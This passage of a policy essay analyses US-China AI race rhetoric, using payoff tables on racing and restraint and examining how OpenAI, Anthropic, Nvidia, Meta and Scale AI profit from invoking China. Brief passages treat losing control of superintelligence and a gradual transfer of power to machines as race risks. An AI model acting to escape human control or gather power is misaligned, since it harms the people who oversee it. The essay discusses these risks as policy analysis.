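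Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead provides bargaining power, citing the history of nuclear weapons. He says the United States used its lead to establish rules against their spread, offering help with peaceful nuclear power in return. But the United States failed to get Soviet agreement to international control when it was the only country with the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs only after inspections and controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries later drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and when it was signed in 1968, both had thousands of warheads. The treaty is a better example of two strong rivals restraining other countries than of a leader restraining its rival.

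### How long a lead could last

Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months is two to four times the present gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be only 13 or 14 months behind if they had no American labs to follow. Even the bottom of Anthropic's range may therefore require stopping distillation and nearly every other way Chinese labs learn from American ones, including reading about their methods. The top of the range would also require a much larger gap in compute, or AI that speeds up its own development.

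It also matters whether progress comes from chips or ideas. In May, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated. Both statements can be true if chips mainly help researchers find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But algorithms are harder to keep in the country than chips, which customs officers can stop, because people can carry algorithms abroad in their heads. Aschenbrenner thought a researcher could explain the most important ones in an hour's call.

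*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a lab needs only a sixth as much compute to match a model from a year before. If an American lab uses 11 times as much compute as a Chinese lab that learns about every new algorithm immediately, a rough calculation suggests the Chinese lab could match today's American model in about 16 months, when algorithms would be 11 times as efficient. If efficiency only tripled each year, it would need about 26 months.

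Fast algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lead that an advantage in chips provides, unless the leader can keep its ideas secret, which is difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means they could resist a determined attack by a powerful state. They doubt that companies could close the gap in a few months. A country that stole a finished model would not need to discover the algorithms. Better security is one of the few measures that would clearly help the defenders' plan without provoking anyone, and it would also protect dangerous models from criminals.

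### Whether seeking dominance defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* turns the beliefs of those who want to race against them. If superintelligence would give its owner a sudden, decisive advantage, China has reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China hasn't realised how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
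- The United States hides its project. But the data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be very hard to conceal.
- China thinks it can still win. But then the contest is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for the defenders' case. A wide lead reduces the pressure to skip safety tests, but it gives China more reason to attack before it is too late. Better security has a similar drawback, since a rival that can't steal a model has more reason to destroy it. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would give one country such an advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues that the entente strategy is against America's security interests (*The AGI Entente Delusion*).

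Aschenbrenner saw the danger of a last-minute attack, which is one reason he wanted to offer China a deal once its defeat was clear. But the deal depends on an American promise not to interfere, which the United States could break at any time if it had overwhelming power. Chinese leaders would have to trust the United States just when they had lost the ability to resist it. Years of American talk about dominating the world would make the promise harder to believe.

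Anthropic can reply that it isn't seeking a sudden, decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of staying generally ahead in technology, and their argument applies only to the race. A slowly growing advantage would give China less reason for a desperate attack. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison to marines and swordsmen, or with a lead that Anthropic expects to keep growing. China would have reason to fear a growing two-year lead if a three-year lead could decide a war.

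Katzke and Futerman also show how a sensible government could decide to race. Suppose American leaders think they would have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they built it. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They would choose to build it. An agreement that cut China's chance below 10% would reverse the decision. So would learning that the chance had been 5% all along and someone had exaggerated it. A warning about China can therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how accurate it is.

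The two sides disagree most about how much a country would gain by winning alone. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other country is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even poor inspections might give enough assurance. If winning alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each country would race whatever the other did. Aschenbrenner's pessimism about treaties makes sense if winning is worth that much, but Katzke and Futerman think it is worth much less because the winner might face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

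Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case in stages. They begin with payoffs that favour racing and change two of them:

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

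Their first change reflects risks that remain even if engineers make AI do what its owners want, such as deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. A race leaves less time to address these risks through laws and treaties, and less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it.

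The second change reflects doubts about how large a lead a country would need to dominate a rival. It might dominate one whose AI is 15 generations behind but not one whose AI is a single generation behind. Catching up is easier for labs than advancing the frontier, and a rival can steal models or sabotage data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after these changes, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. In the last column, a country never does worse by racing, and it does better if there is any chance that its rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If China were certain to race whenever the United States did, then with these payoffs American restraint would be better only if it reduced the chance of China racing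 to below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the exact numbers mean little, but their argument fails without some effect of this kind.

They have some reason to expect one. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave their models away. An American race could persuade China to start racing too. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would make mutual restraint more valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Dung wrote with six colleagues, argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

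Defenders can reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models may soon do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this but point out that a test is of little use if nobody can stop development when a model fails it. Aschenbrenner would agree, since he wants a lead in order to make stopping possible. The disagreement is about whether a country that has spent years racing could still stop once it was ahead.

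### The same policy in a different tone

Chip controls, laboratory security and rules against distillation might all be good policies even if much of the rhetoric about China is harmful. Mowshowitz takes roughly this position. In a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, he agreed about export controls but did not think an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes.

The record in Washington only modestly supports the defenders' view that the language has to be hostile. The first broad chip controls came before Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays. Jake Sullivan had argued publicly for a large lead without predicting the end of the free world. Trump has talked more bluntly about winning while loosening limits on chip sales to China. Someone who thinks the country is in a race can support either withholding chips or selling them to make the world depend on American technology.

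Defenders of urgent warnings fairly argue that calm language is easier to ignore, and in June 2026 Amodei thought governments were at least a year behind the technology. Softer language may also achieve little in Beijing, as Xi's reaction to Sullivan's "small yard" suggests.

Some of the policies are easier to separate from hostility than others. A company can protect its models from theft by anyone, and Congress can outlaw fraudulent accounts no matter who opens them, without anyone calling China an enemy. Chip controls are harder to separate because they are meant to hold particular countries back. Gentler language would not change that purpose, though it could avoid suggesting that the United States wants to rule the world.

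How Washington says the controls could end may matter more than its tone. Amodei's coalition at least has conditions for joining, although the one about repression would require the Communist Party to change how it governs. A narrower offer might lift some of the limits on chips once both countries had complied with inspections of large data centres and shared safety tests for a set period. American officials could still say plainly that they don't trust the Chinese government. Chinese officials would have something to gain by agreeing, and less reason to think the United States meant to keep China behind forever.

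## What AI companies gain from the China argument

Anthropic's plan to protect the American lead would also benefit Anthropic, and most of the companies that warn about China would profit from the policies they recommend. The main study of this pattern is *When the Chips Are Down*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors posted in April 2026. It covers the industry's use of the race argument in chip controls, military contracts and campaigns against regulation. One of the co-authors summarised it in Transformer, where Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

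The study shows that many people who talk about the race benefit from it. It is harder to show that the benefit is their reason, since a company can profit from a warning it believes, and Transformer accepts that some are sincere. Transformer has its own ties through its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and also funded two of the research groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's chip policy. Private statements, changes of position and decisions that lose money are better evidence of motive than a list of who gains.

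### OpenAI's five requests

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times by Transformer's count, and uses it to support all five groups of requests:

| Request | Argument about China | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies | Fewer rules and less legal risk |
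| Promote American AI abroad and keep it from China | China will push its own AI on countries that need infrastructure | More customers and fewer Chinese competitors |
| Treat training on copyrighted works as fair use | Chinese labs will use the same works anyway | Free training data |
| Help to pay for data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Cheaper capital and electricity |
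| Use more AI in government | China has ambitious targets for official use | A very large customer |

OpenAI proposed protecting developers from state laws such as California's SB 1047 in exchange for voluntarily sharing information with the federal government. OpenAI is right that California can't easily enforce such a law against DeepSeek, but the same is true of most American laws. OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to China to want one national rule, since states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

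Sam Altman's change of mind looks more suspicious. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a federal agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, in testimony that Abiri cites, he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". By then OpenAI had stronger competitors and the United States had a president who disliked AI rules. But DeepSeek had also released a model close in capability to the American ones, so someone with no financial interest in OpenAI might have changed his mind too.

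The investor Marc Andreessen has been open about how he uses the argument. According to Responsible Statecraft, he has said that officials he meets in Washington start out favouring regulation but want to beat the Chinese once he brings up China. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website which warned that SB 1047 would let China take the lead. Andreessen has objected to AI regulation on many other grounds, including that developing AI is a moral duty, so he would probably oppose it even if China had no AI industry. He seems to find that the China argument works best on officials, though he may also believe it.

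The copyright request has the weakest connection to China. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." Yet it said in the same submission that China probably has all the data already. Making American companies pay authors would therefore raise the companies' costs without giving Chinese labs anything new. OpenAI was also defending itself against lawsuits by newspapers and authors. In its favour, OpenAI had argued in court long before this submission that training was fair use, and a developer might find it impossible to negotiate with millions of copyright holders. The White House left copyright out of the Action Plan.

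The energy request is much better founded. China does have far more electricity, and OpenAI wrote that an American transmission line can take ten years or more to build. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared this with China's rapid progress on energy in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. But OpenAI also wanted taxpayers to carry some of the risk, through government loans, tax credits and promises to buy computing power. It proposed a national security waiver from environmental review, and use of the Defense Production Act to move data centres up the queue for gas turbines and transformers, which would have made hospitals and factories that needed the same equipment wait longer.

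Since then, the industry's allies have used China against people who object to data centres near their homes. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory that Chinese propaganda is partly behind the opposition. Experts found this far-fetched, and Samm Sacks said Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" rather than causing the opposition. Many residents have more obvious reasons to object, such as their electricity bills.

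OpenAI complained that federal security approval for AI took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It suggested a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, which could include being incorporated in the United States and having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. OpenAI would easily meet these two criteria, which would exclude most small software companies. But many officials who have nothing to sell also think federal purchasing is too slow.

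The government had already chosen the theme when OpenAI wrote its submission, which opens with a quotation from President Trump's January 2025 order about sustaining American "global dominance". Just Security found that submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups shared several themes, including energy, export controls and overriding state laws. OpenAI's thirty mentions of China are therefore better evidence of what it thought the White House wanted to read than of what its executives believed.

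### Contracts and the "AI war"

Companies that sell to the armed forces gain most directly when officials take a foreign threat seriously. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and that both won large contracts in the same period. Palantir's were worth up to $10 billion, and one of Scale's was worth $249 million. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

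These figures are weak evidence that the rhetoric won the contracts. The $10 billion is the most the army may spend under an agreement that merged dozens of existing contracts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also showed armies how useful drones and software could be. And a company that sells military software will naturally employ people who worry about enemies.

Alexandr Wang's "AI war" advertisement connects the threat and the product more closely. In the accompanying letter, Scale AI said that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the American government put roughly 90% into algorithms. Wang wanted the government to adopt the companies' split and spend more in total. On those figures, data and compute together got about 10% of federal AI money, so the share for data alone would at least have tripled. Scale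 sold data, and Wang had become a billionaire by providing contractors around the world to label it (Fortune, 2025). The letter also asked that every federal agency prepare its data for AI by 2027, which would have created more of the kind of work Scale did.

Wang had an innocent reason too. People who think data is the neglected part of AI are more likely to start data companies, and the government may well have been neglecting it. He put his company's name on the advertisement, so readers could see his interest in the outcome. He told Albergotti that he was responding to a new White House that planned to support the technology and was asking the industry for ideas, which explains the advertisement's timing but not its talk of war.

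### One race, opposite chip policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want the United States to win. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which designs such chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Nvidia favors selling American chips to China, which would benefit its business. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, persuaded President Trump in 2025 to drop a ban on selling the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Huang argued that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December Trump also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, for a fee of 25% to the US government. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, in the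 three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Revenue from China could be much higher. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. The two figures are compatible if Chinese companies are buying chips for use abroad.

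Anthropic would benefit from the tighter export controls it supports. They would hold back labs that copy its models and undercut its prices, and might leave more chips for American buyers. The direct cost to Anthropic would be small, because it buys computing power and sells access to models, which it does not offer in China.

Nvidia and Anthropic also each have a serious argument. Nvidia argues that if Chinese labs can't buy its chips, they will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on making better ones. Anthropic argues that access to Nvidia's chips will give Chinese labs better models sooner. David Sacks agreed with Nvidia and most of Biden's advisers agreed with Anthropic, so the disagreement would exist without either company. Chipmakers may also know more than AI labs about how quickly a competitor like Huawei can improve.

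In its 2025 submission, OpenAI took a position between the two that also suited its business. It supported controls on China but wanted to remove limits on how much compute friendly countries could buy. It called the world outside China and a few of its allies the "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for all potential customers, and proposed a coordinated ban on Huawei chips. OpenAI had a security reason for avoiding Chinese AI, since Chinese law can compel companies such as DeepSeek to hand over users' data. But Chinese models were also cheap, and by 2026 competition from them was forcing American companies to cut their prices.

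Meta uses the race to argue for yet another policy, support for American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg argued that a few institutions should not control superintelligence, and he presented open models as part of the answer. He wanted to remove the "hurdles" facing American open models so that they could be the best in the world. The Standard's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that flexible rules would help Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic as well as against Chinese developers. Zuckerberg also warned that the United States could lose to China unless it built power plants and data centres faster, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*.

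Meta and Anthropic disagree almost completely about distillation. Other labs copy Anthropic's models, and Anthropic wants the government to stop Chinese labs from doing so. Eastern Eye's *Mark Zuckerberg's AI vision* reports that Zuckerberg defended the technique and wanted fewer restrictions on how American companies train open models. Distillation is more useful to a company that is trying to catch up than to one that is ahead.

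Meta can fairly say that it has released open models since 2023, so it didn't invent this belief to fit the politics of 2026. But it has been less consistent than the essay suggests. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, describe how Meta had turned over the previous year to models it could keep private and charge for. Chinese labs and soldiers can also download open models, which is awkward for Meta. In 2025 it told the White House that the country needed open models to beat China, but didn't mention that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta's best reply is that good Chinese open models already exist, so China would lose little if American ones disappeared.

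Each company arrived at a policy that helped its own sales. That would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all started from the race with China and worked out what the country needed, so it is the best circumstantial evidence of self-interest. The companies need not be lying, because people easily believe arguments that would make them richer.

### Officials, employees and investors

A company may also talk about China to get the attention of national security officials. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* summarises a New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman began telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One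 official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

No secret Chinese crash programme has come to light, and China's scattered compute suggests that none existed even years later. Altman may have heard rumours that made China's national AI plan, published in July 2017, sound like one. The official was also giving an opinion about Altman's motives, which nobody can check directly. But a founder who asks for billions because of a foreign project should have better evidence than rumours that it exists.

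In the same year, OpenAI's leaders discussed what insiders called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, then the company's ethics adviser, told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman had talked about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company, because not doing so becomes "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. The plan never went beyond discussion, but it shows that people inside a leading lab understood, well before ChatGPT, that the lab could make money from governments' fear of each other.

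AI companies have other ways to get officials' attention besides race rhetoric. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Among Trump's senior technology advisers, Michael Kratsios used to be a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Officials who already know a company's executives will take their calls whether or not they mention China. Some officials bring up China themselves, since Washington was worried about it before any AI lab had much to sell.

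A lab also needs a justification that its own staff can accept, as the employees who stopped the countries plan showed. Many researchers at frontier labs think they are building something dangerous. Continuing must be easier if they believe the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise build it first. The New Yorker compared Altman with Robert Oppenheimer, who recruited physicists to the atomic bomb project by warning about the Nazis. It is plausible that the China argument helps labs recruit and keep researchers, but there is little evidence about how many join or stay because of it. High pay, interesting work and the fear that a less careful American lab will build it first would explain most of their decisions.

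Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest case of an investor who gains from the China argument. Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", which called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The essays advertised the fund's strategy, and the fund would gain if governments took his advice. An honest forecaster would also put money behind his forecast. But Aschenbrenner's investments will pay off if American companies keep building data centres, whatever China does, so they are better evidence that he believes in AI than that he believes in the race.

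### Decisions that cost money

It is easier to judge whether a company means its warnings about China when acting on them costs it money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by Chinese entities, even those operating outside China. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at about $5 billion, so it gave up perhaps 5% of its sales.

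The ban is moderately good evidence that Anthropic's concern about China is sincere, because a company that used China only as a talking point would have kept the money. However, a patient company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Large Chinese technology companies also build competing models, and a lab has reason to stop competitors from studying its products closely. The ban also made Anthropic more credible when it asked Congress for tighter chip controls. OpenAI had blocked access from China the year before, so Anthropic was going further with a policy that another lab had already adopted.

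Amodei took a greater risk with Nvidia. In November 2025 Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic needs, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The remark insulted both a major investor and the US president's trade policy, so Amodei more likely meant it than said it to win favour.

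Early in 2026 Anthropic also refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although this endangered a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The dispute wasn't about China, but it counts against the idea that Anthropic warns about China mainly to win defence contracts, because the company could have kept this one by agreeing to those uses.

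Nvidia and Scale AI have faced no comparable test in public, since the policies they supported also served their profits, so their sincerity is unknown. Meta's record is less flattering. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a stunt to court the Chinese government. By his 2018 Senate hearing he was warning about Chinese competitors. His opinion of China changed when his interests did, but Beijing had also spent years refusing to let Facebook into the country, which might reasonably have altered his opinion.

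Sincerity is weak evidence that a belief is true. People who think AGI is near and will decide the future are more likely to found AI companies, and people who think the idea is silly rarely apply to work at them. A lab can therefore be full of people who sincerely believe in a race, even if none of them has studied China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that the race to superintelligence is a fiction applies equally whether people spread the idea for money or out of conviction.

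Nobody has shown that commercial motives cause the rhetoric. The evidence consists of company interests that match the arguments, a few reported private remarks, and some changes of position that have more than one possible explanation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier research, finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the framing because they see AI as central to national security, while critics say it also serves technology companies and defence contractors. Internal lobbying documents could provide better evidence, as could checking whether a company's language changed after its business in China suddenly grew or collapsed.

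No one has proven that the rhetoric gets companies what they want, either. Shakeel Hashim, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works". Knowing what works is part of a lobbyist's job, but lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail, as they did with the moratorium on state AI laws. Samm Sacks thinks the argument may be losing its force, because treating every issue as a matter of national security involving China makes the label meaningless.

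### Why a worried company might use it anyway

A company might use race rhetoric even if its own executives thought it made war more likely, because the company gets the benefit while everyone shares the added risk.

Suppose ten companies could each gain $200 million from escalatory rhetoric, through contracts or lighter rules. Each company that uses it raises the chance of a war by 0.01 percentage points. A war would cost each company $500 billion and the world as a whole $50 trillion. All of these numbers are invented. One company's rhetoric then adds $50 million to its own expected losses (0.01% of $500 billion) and the same to those of each of the other nine. The outcomes for any one company are:

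| | The other nine stay quiet | The other nine use the rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| It stays quiet | $0 | −$450 million |
| It uses the rhetoric | +$150 million | −$300 million |

The company is $150 million better off using the rhetoric, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each is $300 million worse off than if none did. Together they raise the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, at an expected cost to the world of $50 billion.

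If only one company stops making the China argument, the risk falls only a little. In the example, this removes a tenth of the added risk, and in practice it might remove less, because hearing the argument from nine companies may influence officials almost as much as hearing it from ten. The company also loses influence over policy to its competitors. If Anthropic stopped talking about China, Nvidia would have an easier time arguing for chip sales, and an Anthropic executive could sincerely think that outcome more dangerous than some harsh rhetoric.

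Two remedies follow from the same arithmetic. Officials could make the rhetoric less profitable by asking for evidence before they act on it. If the gain fell below $50 million, each company would do better to keep quiet. Alternatively, the companies could agree to tone it down. This would be much easier to check than an agreement to slow AI development, because advertisements and submissions to the government are public and nobody would need to inspect a data centre. The agreement would have to cover trade associations and super PACs, which could otherwise say what the companies had promised not to.

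Real companies differ from the ten in the example. The head of a famous lab probably influences Beijing and Washington more than a small supplier does, so their speaking adds more risk. Executives who accept the defenders' case see no dilemma, because they expect warnings about China to make war less likely. Some executives may also benefit from these warnings without estimating the risk, which is hard to measure and which they can easily leave to diplomats.

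### When Washington believes it

Companies that describe their models as decisive for national security give the government a reason to take control of them. Aschenbrenner expected the government to end up running the effort to build AGI. OpenAI seems to have seen this danger in 2025. In its submission, it asked for a partnership with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and it wanted any export controls on model weights, the files that make up a trained model, to leave room for promoting American models abroad.

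In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's order had stated that it did not create one. Anthropic had spent years asking Washington to use export controls on chips, and the government used the same kind of power on the company's own products.

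Models that can break into computer networks would have alarmed officials even if nobody had mentioned China, so race rhetoric does not fully explain the order. But years of hearing that these models would decide the balance of power made it easier for officials to treat them like weapons, and harder for the companies to object that the models were ordinary software.

The Defense Production Act is another power that companies may regret recommending. OpenAI wanted the government to use the act so that companies could get transformers and turbines sooner. During the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the government's terms.

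Nvidia has probably lost more than any other company from Washington's belief in the race, since the controls took away most of a market it had once dominated. Huang seemed to understand the problem. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, he warned ministers against fear-driven messages about AI, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He then told them that the worst outcome was to be "left behind", a message that also appeals to fear but helps sell chips.

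Few companies have talked less about China in response to government control. In his August essay, Zuckerberg opposed a "rigid process and review timeline" for new models and proposed that labs and government testers work more closely together instead. He warned that even a one-month delay could put American leadership at significant risk while foreign models raced ahead.
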